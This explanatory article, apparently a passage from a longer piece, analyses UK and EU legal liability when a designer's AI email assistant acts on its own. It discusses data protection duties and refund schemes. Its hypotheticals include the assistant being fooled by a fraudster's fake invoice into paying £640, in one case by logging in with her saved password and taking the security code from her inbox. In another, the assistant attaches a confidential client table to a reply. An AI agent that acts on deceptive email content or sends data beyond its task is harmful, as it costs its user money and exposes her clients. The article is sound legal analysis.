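The designer's assistant reads every message sent to her, whether or not the sender would have agreed. Data protection law in the UK and the EU exempts individuals who handle personal data for purely personal or household purposes. That exemption would normally cover someone who lets an agent read her sister's messages, but it does not cover the company that runs the agent. The sister could ask the company for a copy of any data it holds about her.

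The designer is outside the exemption because she handles clients' data for work. She needs a legal ground for using the data and must tell people who receives their data. If the vendor handles the data on her behalf, she also needs a contract that restricts what the vendor does with it. Business plans often include such a contract, but consumer subscriptions may not, so the cheapest plan could put her in breach even if the assistant makes no mistakes.

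A client's contract can be stricter. If a user has promised a client not to show an unreleased product to any third party, connecting the mailbox that contains the product drawings to an AI assistant may break that promise, even if nobody at the vendor looks at them.

### One mistaken payment

Suppose a thief emails the designer a £640 invoice that looks like one from her print shop, and the assistant pays it by bank transfer. The thief owes her the money, but she is unlikely to find him. If she owed the print shop £640, she normally still does, because paying an impostor doesn't settle the debt.

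Her claim against her payment provider depends on how the assistant paid. If it used the provider's own server and she had turned off confirmations there, the provider will say that she authorised the payment. She could then ask for reimbursement as a victim of fraud and expect at least £540 after the deduction. But the scheme covers customers whom a fraudster deceived into paying, and she was asleep when the assistant paid. She could argue that deceiving her tool amounts to deceiving her, since the law treats what the tool does as her own act. No court is known to have ruled on that argument. The provider could also argue that she was grossly negligent in letting any stranger's email start a payment.

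If the assistant instead logged in with her saved password and took the security code from her inbox, she has a better argument that she never consented in the agreed form. She would then get back all but £35, or £605. However, the provider could again argue that she was grossly negligent, because she had given an agent both her password and access to the mailbox that receives her codes.

She could also claim that the vendor failed to take reasonable care, for example by not warning her when she created the trigger. This claim is also untested, and the vendor would cite its terms and the approval setting she had turned off. Pursuing the claim could easily cost more than the £640 she lost.

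The case would be simpler if the assistant refunded £85 to the wrong customer through an honest error. The customer would generally have to return the money, because English law lets people recover money paid by mistake. The customer might argue that no person made a mistake, but would still have no right to the £85.

### One leaked email

Suppose the assistant answers a new enquiry and attaches the table with every client's rates and unpaid invoices. If the designer had promised a client confidentiality, she has broken that promise, and it is no defence that software sent the file. This much is settled, but the client must prove a loss to recover more than a token sum.

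If the table names any individuals, this is also a personal data breach. She must record it, and she must report it to the UK's data protection regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. She may not have to report it if a few prices went to one person who deleted them, but a list of people in debt is more serious. She has these duties even if the model chose the wrong file, provided she decides how the data are used.

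Nobody has settled how she and the vendor would share the cost. Under UK data protection law, if both companies were responsible for the damage, the person harmed can claim full compensation from either, and the one that pays can recover the other's share. The vendor would argue that she let the assistant send files without approval, while she would argue that a competent assistant would not attach a client list to a reply about opening hours. If the client in California sued there, neither could use the AI's autonomy as a defence, but both could still make these arguments.

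To make hers, she would need to know which files the model opened and why it had the table at all. The vendor has those records. She can request her own personal data from the vendor, but it normally has a month to reply, and she must decide whether to report the leak long before then.
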